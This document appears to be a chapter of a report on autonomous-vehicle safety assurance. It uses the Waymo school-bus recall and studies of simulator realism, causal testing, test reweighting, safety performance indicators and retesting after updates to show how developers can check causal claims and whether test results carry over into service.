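Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed on 10 December, gives a specific cause. Waymo's software includes features that keep a vehicle from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. Afterwards, the software sometimes treated a robotaxi waiting for a school bus as being in the way, and the robotaxi drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing. Engineers found the fault in October while investigating an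 increase in such events, and the company installed a fix on all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. Waymo linked the fault to 12 citations, all dated between 25 September and 14 November, and to no collisions.

Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said the updates had improved performance "to a level better than human drivers" (KSAT, *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping for school buses*, 2025). But the Austin school district had counted 20 citations by 1 December (CBS News, *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*, 2025). By late January it had documented 23 incidents, which bus cameras had recorded (Education Week, 2026).

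On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006, covering 2,895 vehicles, to determine whether the remedy was adequate and what had caused the later incidents. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that, according to the filing, "a majority" of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after 17 November 2025, but the total is confidential. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

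### What the incident counts can show

The later incidents disprove the claim that Waymo's vehicles no longer pass stopped school buses, but the fix may still have removed the fault, because a vehicle can pass a bus for other reasons.

One incident had a different immediate cause. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes how an empty Waymo robotaxi stopped for a bus in Austin on 12 January 2026. The robotaxi sent remote staff a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the robotaxi drove past the extended stop arms. The agent's wrong answer is a rival explanation to the recalled fault, although the software also contributed by needing remote help. The NTSB has not determined the probable cause.

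Other causes may also have contributed before the fix. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) reported six incidents in Atlanta since May. If any of them happened before the August release, that release did not cause it. Austin's school district had documented 19 violations by 20 November, more than the 12 citations that Waymo linked to the fault across all cities. NHTSA investigated any passing of a school bus that was loading or unloading, whereas the recall covered only cases in which a vehicle stopped or began to stop and then drove on too early.

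That most of the incidents happened after the fix is also weak evidence about the incident rate, because the period after the fix was much longer. Suppose that all the earlier incidents happened in the nine weeks after mid-September, when Waymo had broadly deployed the faulty release, and that 36 school weeks followed the fix, with a larger fleet meeting 1.5 times as many stopped buses each week. The vehicles would then have met six times as many buses after the fix as before it. Even if the fix cut incidents per bus encounter by 80 per cent, 55 per cent of all the incidents would still have happened after it.

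The fix looks worse under a different assumption. If the incidents stopped at the end of February, they happened in about 12 school weeks, and the vehicles would have met only twice as many buses as before the fix. A majority of incidents in that period would mean the rate had fallen by less than half, if at all. It would also suggest that something after February solved the problem, such as a later software change or better instructions to remote staff.

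The size of the fleet is only a rough guide to exposure. NHTSA listed 3,871 units in a 2026 recall of the same generation of software, for a fault at motorway construction zones. That is nearly twice its October 2025 estimate of the fleet, but neither figure measures how many school buses the vehicles met. School buses also run far less during the summer holidays, so "no citations since March" is weaker evidence than eight months of school without a citation would be.

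Reporting may have changed too. Once the recall was in the news, school staff had more reason to look for Waymo vehicles in their camera footage. When NHTSA requested Waymo's records, it also asked the company to count multiple reports of the same incident separately, so the number of reports could grow without more incidents.

Peña's comparison with human drivers needs figures for how often each group encounters school buses. Austin's schools reported thousands of stop-arm violations in the 2025–26 school year, mostly by human drivers, according to School Bus Fleet. On 12 January, five other vehicles passed the same bus as the Waymo. But human drivers encounter far more school buses than Waymo's vehicles do, so these numbers do not show which group passes them more often per encounter.

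### Methods that separate one cause from another

*Switching a component off.* To test the claim about the braking monitor, the developer could run 1,000 simulated encounters with the monitor and 1,000 without it. Suppose the shuttle hits the pedestrian in four runs with the monitor and six without it. Then 996 runs ended safely with the monitor on, but 994 also ended safely without it. The difference of two collisions could be due to chance, so the developer would need many more runs to tell whether the monitor reduces collisions.

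The monitor matters most when something else fails, so the developer could also test it by fault injection, deliberately disabling the driving software's braking in another set of encounters. If the shuttle then hits 700 pedestrians in 1,000 runs without the monitor and 90 with it, the monitor prevents 87 per cent of the collisions that would follow this fault. The developer would need other evidence to estimate how often the fault occurs on the road.

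Engineers can feed recordings of the 26 earlier incidents to versions 3.0 and 3.1 and compare when each one brakes. The traffic and weather are identical, so they cannot explain a difference. Once the new version acts differently, however, the recording no longer shows how a pedestrian would have reacted, and the engineers have to simulate the rest. They should also replay uneventful trips, because recordings of the old version's failures can show where the new one is better but are unlikely to show where it is worse.

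In a staged rollout, the developer could install version 3.1 on five shuttles chosen at random and leave version 3.0 on the other five for six weeks. Both groups would encounter the same weather and departing tourists. The attendants should rotate between the groups and, if possible, not know which version they are watching. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* lists model updates during a study and spillovers between groups among the threats to internal validity. Spillover could occur on a shared loop if an updated shuttle stops more often, delays the shuttle behind it and changes that shuttle's record.

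Some vehicles received the fix before others during Waymo's 12-day rollout, which allowed a comparison of this kind. Citations were too rare for that comparison to be useful. At the earlier pace of 12 in about seven weeks, the whole fleet would have received about three during the rollout. The vehicles' own records of every stopped bus they met would have provided far more data. Even with those records, the comparison could not have isolated the fix's effect, because the same release contained other changes to behaviour around school buses.

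*Matched benchmarks.* When nobody can assign the driver at random, analysts can compare automated vehicles with human drivers in similar conditions. Suppose human drivers have two crashes per million km on quiet streets and eight on busy ones, and drive equally on both, for an average of five. If an automated fleet does 90 per cent of its driving on quiet streets, the matched human benchmark is

0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 8 = 2.6 crashes per million km

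A fleet with two crashes per million km is 60 per cent below the unmatched average but only 23 per cent below the matched one. Published comparisons of Waymo with human drivers adjust for some such differences, but matching removes only the differences that analysts have measured. If the fleet also stays in the depot during storms, a benchmark matched only by street type will still make it look safer than it is.

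### Causal testing in a driving simulator

Developers often have many old test logs but no controlled experiment. *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (Foster, Hierons and colleagues, 2025) studies causal testing, which can use such logs. A tester draws a causal diagram of the system, states the expected effect of one variable on another, uses the diagram to identify other variables that could bias the estimate, and adjusts for them statistically. If the diagram has no arrow between two variables, the method assumes that neither directly affects the other.

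Foster and colleagues applied it to CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, with four automated drivers. Two were learned systems using sensor data, and two were "privileged" programs that received information such as the positions of other road users. The drivers ran 300 or 132 existing scenarios in one simulated town, with two car models and two versions of CARLA.

One test measured whether changing the car affected how well the software drove. Each run received a score from 1 for no infraction down to 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian. Switching from a Lincoln to a small BMW lowered the average score of both learned drivers, which had trained only in the Lincoln, by about 0.11, with 95 per cent intervals that excluded zero. One privileged driver did slightly better in the BMW, and the other showed no clear difference. A safety case for a learned driver in a new vehicle would miss this effect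 if it relied on the driver's record in the old one.

Foster and colleagues then repeated the test with each car driving a different half of the scenarios. The estimates for the learned drivers were −0.115 and −0.102, close to the originals. The calculation did not adjust for scenario difficulty, so it worked only because the two halves were similar enough in difficulty. If one car had driven an easier half, it would have given a wrong answer.

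Another test checked whether CARLA deducted the right penalty for each infraction. The estimates matched the official penalties when the analysis accounted for the time a vehicle spent outside its lane. Without that adjustment, two correct penalties appeared to be wrong. One estimate for collisions with other vehicles was 0.48 instead of 0.60.

In the remaining test, Foster and colleagues examined whether a newer version of CARLA ran more slowly. Heavy traffic could bias the comparison, and CARLA did not record the amount of traffic by default. They therefore used route length as an instrument, a variable that affects the outcome only through the supposed cause and has no link to the hidden confounder. For one learned driver, the estimated computing time per simulated second rose from 4.5 seconds on the older version to 6.8 on the newer one. They also modified the software to record traffic,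 and the estimates adjusted for it were similar, at 4.5 and 6.7 seconds. But for that driver on the older version, ignoring traffic gave almost exactly the same result as adjusting for it, so this was not a hard test of whether an instrument can remove serious bias.

The study shows that causal testing can detect some effects in a simulator without a purpose-built experiment, but it cannot make up for missing data on conditions that never occurred. Foster and colleagues note that every condition of interest must have some chance of appearing in the data. The town shuttle's trial does not meet this requirement for driving without attendants.

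### Structural causal world models

A structural causal model replaces the arrows in a diagram with equations that specify how each variable depends on its direct causes. Engineers can then change one variable and calculate the consequences. In *Structural Causal World Models for Safety Assurance of AI-based Autonomy* (2026), Zou, Stefanakos and colleagues propose using such models to describe the conditions in which an autonomous system can operate safely. Their models combine causal relationships with fixed rules and probabilities, cover both the system's internal workings and its environment, and are written so that a computer can check them. Intended uses include tracing hazards to their causes and adjusting safety limits to the circumstances.

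A very small model of the town shuttle shows how this could work. Its stopping distance depends on its speed v, its braking delay of 0.1 seconds and its deceleration a:

stopping distance = 0.1v + v²/(2a)

The road surface determines the deceleration a. On wet leaves, a is only 2 m/s², so the shuttle needs about 18 metres to stop from 30 km/h. If the engineers lower the speed in the model to 22 km/h and change nothing else, the stopping distance falls to just under the 10 metres at which the monitor acts. The safety case could then include a lower speed limit for wet leaves and explain the reason for it.

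A causal model's answers are only as accurate as its equations. A model of Waymo's vehicles that left out the remote staff could not have represented the immediate cause of the January incident. The University of York similarly asks whether the internal models that AI systems use to make decisions represent the assumptions and causal relationships on which safety claims depend. A developer who uses a causal model in a safety case therefore needs evidence for the model's arrows and equations, for example from fault injection or track tests.

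### When a low total risk is enough

Someone could object that if the total risk is low, a safety case does not need to establish why. Passengers and pedestrians care whether the shuttle injures them, not whether the monitor, the driving software or an attendant prevents the injuries.

The town doesn't need a causal explanation if it wants to continue exactly what it has already measured. If version 3.1 had driven 50 million km on the loop with attendants and injured nobody, and the town planned to keep the same software, staff, routes and hours, the record would be enough to support the claim, which would be about the shuttle and attendant together.

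Autonomous systems rarely stay the same for that long. Waymo's features for giving way to buses were in place before August 2025, and by the company's account the fault appeared only after a change to a different part of the software. Knowing that earlier versions rarely passed school buses would not have helped anyone predict the fault unless they also knew why those versions rarely did so. The fault did not show up in the total risk either. When Waymo announced the recall, it also cited 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers.

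The cause also matters whenever a developer relies on a safeguard in a safety case. If the case uses the monitor to justify removing attendants, the monitor must be able to do what the attendants did. If the attendants kept the injury rate low but the developer attributes this to the monitor, the developer will remove the wrong safeguard.

A reviewer can concentrate the causal checks on claims about anything the developer intends to change, remove or rely on, and does not have to explain every kilometre driven safely.

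### Evidence for a causal claim

The developer should state the counterfactual in one sentence and identify the comparison that stands in for it. The records that NHTSA requested from Waymo, in NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), are a useful starting list, because most of them help to test a particular alternative explanation:

| Record | Alternative explanation it helps to test |
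|---|---|
| How many stopped school buses each vehicle has met | The vehicles met more buses |
| Software version at the time of each incident | The vehicle did not yet have the fix |
| Whether a supervisor was on board, and when the vehicle asked for remote help | A person caused or prevented the incident |
| How Waymo first learned of each incident | People were looking harder |
| Date, purpose and extent of every related design change | Another change produced the result |
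| Time and place of each incident | Routes or hours changed |

Outsiders usually depend on the developer for these records. In Topka's email *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (2025), the head of NHTSA's defects office asked Waymo on 24 November 2025 whether a fix existed, a week after the company had finished installing one.

To show that a fix worked, the developer also needs a comparison group or a replay of the same scenes with and without the fix. To show that a safeguard worked, the developer needs runs with the safeguard switched off, including runs with the component failure it guards against. To show that the automated driver is better than human drivers, the developer needs a human benchmark matched for route, time and weather, and a list of the differences that the matching doesn't account for.

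If the town shuttle's developer has the camera counts but no comparison group, it could write, "Logged incidents fell by 14, from 26 to 12, after we installed version 3.1. Smaller crowds account for about 11 of those 14, and we have not established that the new software caused the rest."

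## Checking external validity: will the result hold in operation?

In the trial, the town shuttles drove by day from March to November with attendants on board. The town wants to run them without attendants, all year, from 6 a.m. to midnight. To check external validity, a reviewer lists the differences between the trial and the planned service, asks whether each one could affect safety, and looks for evidence that it does not.

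### Six steps from test to service

A result may have to carry over several steps before it applies to the service, and it can fail at any of them.

| Step | What differs | How this could make the shuttle less safe | Evidence that it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator to test track | Sensor data, braking, timing | The real camera misses a pedestrian whom the simulated camera detects | The same encounters in both, with the same outcomes |
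| Test track to road | Traffic, clutter, people who move unlike a dummy | A parked van hides a child | Supervised road driving, with late detections counted per encounter |
| City to city | Road layout, signs, local habits, animals | Pedestrians expect vehicles to give way where the shuttle does not | Supervised driving in the new city and a study of its hazards |
| Season to season | Light, road surface, clothing | Wet leaves lengthen the stopping distance | Braking and detection tests in each season |
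| One software version to the next | Code, training data, sometimes sensors | A repair for one situation causes a fault in another | Repeated tests and replays of earlier recordings |
| Attended to unattended | Nobody on board can press the stop button | A hazard that attendants used to catch becomes a collision | A review of every intervention, then driving with supervisors outside the vehicle |

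A reviewer cannot demand evidence about every difference, because no two days on the loop are identical. A difference matters if it changes what the sensors receive, how the shuttle moves, how other people behave or who can intervene. New paint on the town hall probably changes none of these. A new hedge beside a crossing is also a small change to the town, but it matters because it hides pedestrians.

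Betschinske and colleagues point out that a test vehicle's movement and vibration may affect its sensors, so a detector's results may not carry over to another vehicle with the same cameras. They value test tracks for producing realistic data under controlled conditions, but consider the strongly simplified surroundings the main drawback.

### Volvo's kangaroo problem

Volvo had studied moose, reindeer and cows in Sweden to help its cars avoid collisions with large animals. In 2015 it sent a team to the Australian Capital Territory to film kangaroos, which it described as smaller and more erratic, according to the World Economic Forum (2017). The Swedish experience did not carry over. ITS International's *Kangaroos confusing autonomous vehicles* explains that Volvo's software judged an animal's distance using the ground as a reference. David Pickett, Volvo Australia's technical manager, said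 that a kangaroo in mid-air looked further away than it was, then closer when it landed.

Simple geometry shows how large such an error can be. Suppose a camera is 1.4 metres above a flat road, and the software assumes that an animal's feet are on the ground. It extends the line from the camera through the feet until the line meets the road, and takes that point as the animal's position. For a moose standing 20 metres away, the answer is correct. For a kangaroo 20 metres away with its feet half a metre in the air, the answer is

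20 × 1.4 / (1.4 − 0.5) = 31 metres

This illustration is not Volvo's actual calculation, but it explains why more testing in Sweden would have been unlikely to reveal the problem. The assumption about feet was nearly always true there, so nobody had a reason to write it down. A reviewer can look for such assumptions by asking how the system obtains its answer and what must be true of the surroundings for that method to work.

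Volvo found the problem by studying local animals while it was still developing the kangaroo system. The case is therefore evidence that a result can fail to carry over between countries and that local testing can catch the failure, but not that the fault caused crashes.

### Reweighting a test result

When failure rates differ between conditions, the average rate in a test depends on how the testers mixed those conditions. If they know the rate in each condition, they can recalculate the average for the mix that the vehicle will meet in service:

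overall failure rate = sum of (share of encounters in a condition × failure rate in that condition)

Suppose a shuttle fails to brake in time once per 100,000 pedestrian encounters in good conditions and once per 1,000 in rain at night. Good conditions accounted for 99 per cent of encounters in the test but will account for 80 per cent in service.

| Condition | Failure rate | Failures per 100,000 encounters, test mix (99:1) | Failures per 100,000 encounters, operating mix (80:20) |
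|---|---|---|---|
| Good conditions | 1 per 100,000 | 0.99 | 0.8 |
| Rain at night | 1 per 1,000 | 1.00 | 20.0 |
| Total | | 2.0 | 20.8 |

The shuttle would fail about ten times as often in service as in the test, although nothing about it has changed.

The calculation assumes that the failure rate within each condition is the same in operation as in testing. If the testers drove in light rain under street lamps, but the service includes storms on an unlit road, then one failure per 1,000 is too low for "rain at night", and using the correct share for each condition will not fix the estimate.

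It also gives great weight to the condition with the least data. A test of 100,000 encounters with the 99:1 mix contains only 1,000 in rain at night, where the testers would expect one failure. If they observe exactly one, the 95 per cent interval for that rate runs from 0.03 to 5.6 failures per 1,000, so the estimate for the service could be anywhere from about 1 to 112 failures per 100,000. They also have a 37 per cent chance of observing none, in which case the estimate would be 0.8 per 100,000 and the shuttle would seem safer in worse weather. The testers can reduce this uncertainty by testing much more in rain at night.

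Reweighting cannot account for a condition that nobody has identified. If one encounter in 1,000 takes place in freezing fog, and the shuttle fails in a tenth of those encounters, the fog adds ten failures per 100,000 encounters. The developer's estimate would stay at 20.8 while the true figure was about 31. The developer does know that it rains at night, but has no failure rate for that condition because the shuttles in the town's trial stopped at 6 p.m.

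Reweighting is also necessary when testers choose difficult situations on purpose, because the raw failure rate then reflects how often those situations appear in the test plan rather than on the road. *Missing Rare Events in Autonomous Vehicle Simulation* supports simulating rare events more often than they happen on the road, since this exercises the system sooner. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) lists the remaining risk and the effect of simulator accuracy among the fundamental open questions in such testing.

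### Comparing simulated and physical tests

*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways a simulator can mislead: false confidence and false alarms. False confidence, the more dangerous of the two, occurs when the system passes in simulation but fails in reality. False alarms are simulated failures that do not happen in reality, and they send engineers after faults that do not exist.

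Fremont and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, measured both with a full-size car. They built a digital copy of a Californian test site and simulated 1,294 versions of one encounter, in which the car turns right while a pedestrian crosses hesitantly. They varied when the pedestrian set off, how far the pedestrian walked before hesitating, and for how long. A run was unsafe if the centres of the car and the pedestrian came within 2.5 metres of each other. This happened in 2 per cent of the simulations, which is not an estimate of risk on the road because the team chose the ranges of pedestrian behaviour. They then repeated seven of the encounters on the real site with a pedestrian dummy, for 23 runs in all:

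| | Unsafe on the track | Safe on the track |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe in simulation | 5 | 3 |
| Safe in simulation | 1 | 14 |

The simulator was good at finding dangerous encounters. One of the five unsafe runs ended with the car hitting the dummy. It was less reliable at identifying safe encounters. In the one run it wrongly predicted to be safe, the car came within 1.94 metres of the dummy instead of the predicted 5.85. One failure in 15 runs is a rate of 7 per cent, but the 95 per cent interval is 0.2 to 32 per cent. The track results also varied. In five runs of one encounter, the smallest distance ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 metres, perhaps partly because the team had to start the dummy by hand.

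In *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) tested a small-scale car indoors, with two driving systems. One detected obstacles with a depth sensor and planned a path around them. The other was a neural network that steered directly from camera images and had learned from real laps in the first of two rooms. Each system drove matching courses in reality, in simulation and in mixed reality, where a real car receives real sensor data with virtual objects added. In the first room, the car also drove with entirely simulated sensor data. Both systems completed every run of an easy course. On the harder tests they failed as follows:

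| Test | Real car | Simulation | Real car, simulated sensors | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth sensor, hard course | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Camera, hard course | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Depth sensor, second room | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 0 of 3 |
| Camera, second room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 3 of 3 |

On the same course, the simulator produced false confidence about one system and false alarms about the other. For the camera system, the error reversed in the second room. A developer therefore cannot correct such a simulator by adding a fixed safety margin.

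With only eight runs each in simulation and reality, a split as uneven as four failures and none would occur about 8 per cent of the time even if the two had the same failure rate. In a follow-up test, the researchers gave the planning software the true positions of the obstacles, and the real car completed all eight runs. This makes chance a less likely explanation and suggests that the depth sensing caused the failures.

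The simulated car also moved unrealistically. With the same throttle commands it travelled 30 per cent further than the real one, and its left turns were 45 per cent too tight. Yet when the planning software had the true obstacle positions, the simulated and real paths nearly matched, because the software corrected the car's course as it drove. The motion errors affected the outcome less than the sensing errors did, even though they looked worse.

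Comparing one simulator with another is cheaper. *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic* (2020) repeated tests of a driver-assistance system in two commercial simulators and concluded that it would be overly optimistic to expect performance to carry over to the road if it does not carry over to a second simulator. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) used pairs of simulators to search for situations in which three lane-keeping systems failed. On average, the rate of failures that occurred in both simulators was 66 per cent higher with this method than with a search in one simulator. Agreement between simulators is weaker evidence than disagreement because both may share the same error, such as a mistaken model of rain.

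Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues reviewed 235 studies of the differences between simulation and reality. Of these, 107 compared sensor data or the results of perception, but only 34 measured safety outcomes such as collisions and near misses. Much of the research therefore shows that simulated images or point clouds have become more realistic, but not that test verdicts have become more reliable.

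### How a simulator earns credibility

A simulator is credible for a particular claim if its errors are too small to change the verdict on that claim. Regulators now ask for evidence of such credibility. On 24 June 2026, the United Nations forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless vehicles. It requires a safety case, validated virtual test environments and monitoring in service (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). Virtual testing tools must meet strict credibility criteria (UN News, 2026).

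The work of establishing credibility, much of which Lambertenghi and colleagues recommend in their review, runs as follows:

1. State the claim and identify the parts of the simulator on which it depends. Practitioners interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of several companies, noted that a simulator good enough for testing a vehicle's planning may be unsuitable for testing its perception.
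2. Run the same encounters in simulation and physically, including some close to the boundary between pass and fail. Keep these encounters separate from any that engineers used to tune the simulator.
3. Report how often the verdicts disagree in each direction.
4. State the conditions that the comparison covered, and justify any claim beyond them.
5. Repeat the affected comparisons when the software, the sensors or the simulator changes.

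Test conditions can be controllable without being realistic. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (2026) argues that simulated rain needs validation against real data even if testers can reproduce it exactly. The crash-test programme Euro NCAP lets manufacturers simulate some tests with perfect perception. This is a reasonable way to assess how a car reacts to a pedestrian it has detected, but it doesn't show whether the car would detect the pedestrian.

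Developers can make some comparisons without new physical tests. *Querying Labelled Data with Scenario Programs for Sim-to-Real Validation* (Kim, Shenoy and colleagues, 2021) describes a way to search real recordings for situations that match a simulated failure, then check whether the system also fails on the real sensor data. Like any replay, this can check detection errors but not a whole manoeuvre.

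If simulated and real results are correlated, simulation can also make an estimate from limited road data more precise. *Sim2Val* (2025) recreated real driving events in a simulator, measured each event both on the road and in simulation, and used the correlation to correct the estimate. If the squared correlation is 0.5, even unlimited extra simulation can at most halve the variance, about the same reduction as doubling the road tests would give.

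### The shuttle's two million scenarios

Version 3.1 of the shuttle's software completed two million simulated scenarios without a collision. Suppose the developer picks 200 of them at random, repeats them on a track with a dummy, and again has no collisions. By the zero-event formula, up to 1.5 per cent of the simulated passes, or 30,000 of the two million, could still be collisions in reality. More simulations would not lower this percentage, because it depends on the number of physical tests.

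A random sample would consist mostly of easy encounters, so the developer should also repeat encounters in which the simulated shuttle only just stopped in time. If the simulated braking distance is half a metre too short, a shuttle that stopped 5 metres from a pedestrian in simulation would still stop in time, but one that stopped 30 centimetres away would hit the pedestrian.

The scenarios must also resemble what happens on the loop. The developer could pick 1,000 encounters at random from the crossing cameras' footage and look for a simulated scenario similar to each. If 50 have no counterpart, the simulation does not cover about 5 per cent of the shuttle's encounters. The cameras would need to run at night and in winter too, or the sample would have the same gaps as the trial.

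### The "proven in use" argument

In a proven in use argument, a developer cites a component's long record with few dangerous failures as evidence that it is safe. *Proven In Use* explains that companies in the process industry used such arguments to keep existing components when new safety standards arrived. The argument's strength is that actual use exposes a component to combinations of events that no test designer thought of, and if the use stays the same, the developer does not need to know which of them mattered.

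That strength becomes a weakness when the environment changes, because nobody knows which features of the old environment kept the component safe or whether the new one has them. Before the Ariane 5 failure, engineers had kept software functions that Ariane 4 used but Ariane 5 did not need, partly to avoid requalifying the component.

The same problem would arise if a drone had flown 10,000 hours over farmland without losing its position, and its operator now wanted to use it to inspect wind turbines at sea. The drone estimates its speed from how the ground moves in the images from a downward-facing camera. Over water the waves move too, so the estimate may be wrong and the drone may drift towards a turbine. The 10,000 hours provide no evidence about this, however reliable the camera and software have been. The operator would need test flights over water, at a safe distance from the turbines,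 with an independent measurement of position.

The developer of the town's shuttles faces this problem when the attendants leave. For each time an attendant pressed the stop button, the developer can simulate what the shuttle would have done otherwise. This misses accidents that attendants prevented without touching the button, for example by waving a pedestrian back. To find those, the developer could have the attendants follow in a car for some weeks, still able to stop the shuttle remotely, and see whether close encounters become more common.

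### Widening the ODD in stages

Instead of moving directly to the full service, the town could widen the operational design domain (ODD) in stages:

1. Keep the attendants and the present hours, and run through the winter.
2. Keep the attendants and extend the hours to midnight.
3. Move the attendants out of the shuttles, in dry weather and daylight only.
4. Run without attendants on board in the dark and in rain.

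The first three stages each change one main thing, so if late braking becomes more common, the developer has a good idea why. The fourth combines changes that the earlier stages introduced separately, and these may interact, so it needs its own caution. Before each stage, the town should decide which results would allow it to continue and which would make it go back.

Stages limit the harm from a mistake, but they produce little direct evidence about injuries. With the planned hours, ten shuttles would drive about 960,000 km a year. They would need 12 years to cover the 11.5 million km without an injury collision required to show that they match the buses' rate. One month of a new stage adds about 80,000 km, which, if no one is injured, rules out only injury collision rates above 37 per million km. The decision to continue must therefore rest largely on more frequent events, such as late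 detections, and on evidence that those events predict harm.

The shuttle also has to detect when it has left its ODD. A thermometer and a rain sensor can detect some conditions, and the operator can keep the shuttles in the depot when forecasters expect ice. For less obvious changes, engineers can add a monitor that compares incoming sensor data with the data used to develop the system. But the size of a statistical difference may not match the danger it poses. In Australia, for example, the monitor might flag the harmless red soil and miss the gap between a kangaroo's feet and the road.

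Engineers should therefore test the monitor on conditions known to affect safety, and measure how many it misses, how often it raises false alarms and how long it takes to detect them. A shuttle at 30 km/h travels 42 metres in five seconds. If the monitor needs that long to detect wet leaves, the shuttle may already have reached a pedestrian it could not stop for. Detection also helps only if the shuttle then responds safely, such as by slowing down or pulling over.

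### Safety performance indicators

UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, requires developers to use safety performance indicators (SPIs) to check their safety cases against operating data. Each SPI attaches a metric and a threshold to a claim. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) explains that crossing the threshold means the claim is false. For the claim that the shuttle recognises pedestrians early enough to stop, the threshold could be one late recognition per 10,000 encounters.

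UL 4600 does not accept lagging indicators, such as injuries, without leading ones, such as late recognitions, because injuries can be too rare to reveal a danger quickly. At the buses' rate, ten shuttles would average one injury collision every four years. Even at ten times that rate, they would have a 29 per cent chance of getting through their first six months without one.

When an SPI crosses its threshold, the developer has to find the cause and respond. Ratiu and colleagues list responses ranging from lowering the vehicles' speed to closing part of the ODD to grounding the fleet. The developer then repairs the system and corrects the safety case.

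An SPI can disprove a claim but cannot confirm it, since the claim may be false without the metric crossing its threshold. If the shuttle counts late recognitions from its own log, it will include pedestrians it recognised late but not those it never recognised. Only an independent source, such as the crossing cameras, can reveal the pedestrians it missed. A large safety case also contains more claims than a developer can monitor, so some will have no SPI.

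Several vehicles may meet the same unfamiliar situation at once. Koopman, Kane and Black give examples including Halloween costumes, extreme weather and the change to summer time, in a passage published alongside *Missing Rare Events in Autonomous Vehicle Simulation*. If the pedestrian detector misses people in costume, all ten shuttles may fail on the same evening, before anyone has analysed the first report.

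Risk can also rise gradually without incidents. Denney and Pai (2024), in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, call this "practical drift" and give the example of an aircraft that taxis autonomously. To clear the runway sooner in good weather, an operator might let the aircraft stray further from the centreline before the automatic guidance disengages. If nothing goes wrong, the looser limit comes to seem safe, and the operator may loosen others. Their illustrative target is one runway excursion per million taxi operations, so excursions are far too rare to reveal the drift early. They therefore also define indicators for individual safeguards, such as how often the guidance fails to disengage when it should.

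Ratiu and colleagues propose monitoring the SPIs themselves. If a collision happens before any leading indicator has crossed its threshold, the set of indicators was inadequate. This is a sensible check, but it identifies the gap only after the collision. They describe the proposal as initial work and have yet to validate it.

### Retesting after updates

An update can invalidate a result even if the roads and the weather stay the same. Bombarda, Carminati and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Analysis of CPSs Over-the-air Updates*, simulated adaptive cruise control and lane keeping in seven car models and 22 driving scenarios. Before any update, the software passed all 224 tests. They then applied five updates, one at a time, and reran the tests for the affected function:

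| Update | Tests failed afterwards | Largest share of failures missed by running fewer tests |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise control limited to 10% of its braking force | 46 of 133 | 15% |
| Cruise control follows at 10 metres instead of 20 and brakes less strongly | 23 of 133 | 4% |
| Lane keeping limited to 10% of its steering range | 33 of 91 | 18% |
| Lane keeping plans 7 steps ahead instead of 30 | 25 of 91 | 68% |
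| Lane keeping gives less weight to the curve ahead | 7 of 91 | 0% |

Most of these updates deliberately weakened the controllers, so ordinary updates would probably cause fewer failures. The last column is more relevant to a safety case. The full set of tests took 59 hours, and Bombarda and colleagues tried running only the car model that had come closest to failing in each scenario before the update. This saved 26 to 30 per cent of the time, but for the fourth update it missed two-thirds of the failures, because the cars closest to failing before the update were often not the ones that failed after it.

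A developer who uses old results to select tests therefore assumes that the update has not changed which situations are dangerous. That may be true after a small repair, but the developer has little reason to believe it after retraining a neural network. Betschinske and colleagues hold that if a developer changes the sensors, the complete system still needs full-scale field testing.

### Evidence that a result will carry over

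For each difference between the evidence and the planned service, the safety case needs either a reason why the difference cannot affect safety or a test result showing that it does not. For the town shuttles, this means:

- braking and detection results from winter, from darkness and from rain at night, with the number of encounters in each condition
- the share of encounters that the town expects in each condition, from camera counts on the loop
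- a comparison of simulated and physical runs that reports disagreements in both directions
- a review of what the attendants did, followed by a period with supervisors outside the vehicles
- for each software update, a list of the results that the developer has tested again and the reason for keeping the others
- SPIs with thresholds and planned responses, at least some of which use data from outside the shuttle

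The ODD should exclude conditions for which the developer does not yet have this evidence. Version 3.1 has driven on the loop only from mid-September to November, in daylight and with attendants on board.

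## Combining the four checks into a decision

After the four checks, the town has a list of doubts about its shuttles and still has to decide whether to run them without attendants. Some doubts, if true, would leave a claim with no support, while others would only make it less precise.

### Five possible decisions

For each doubt, the reviewer asks whether the claim would survive if the doubt were true, and what it would take to find out. The answers lead to one of five decisions:

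- *Accept the claim* if it would survive. A few wrongly labelled images do not matter if the pedestrian detector would meet its target even with all of them counted as misses.
- *Narrow the claim* if the evidence supports only part of it. The trial may support a claim about daylight but not one about midnight.
- *Gather evidence* if an affordable test could settle the doubt. Someone can count how many different people appear in the 10,000 test images.
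- *Add a safeguard* if nobody can settle the doubt soon but the developer can limit the harm, for instance by lowering the speed limit on wet leaves.
- *Refuse the claim* if the doubt proves true, or if none of the other options is available.

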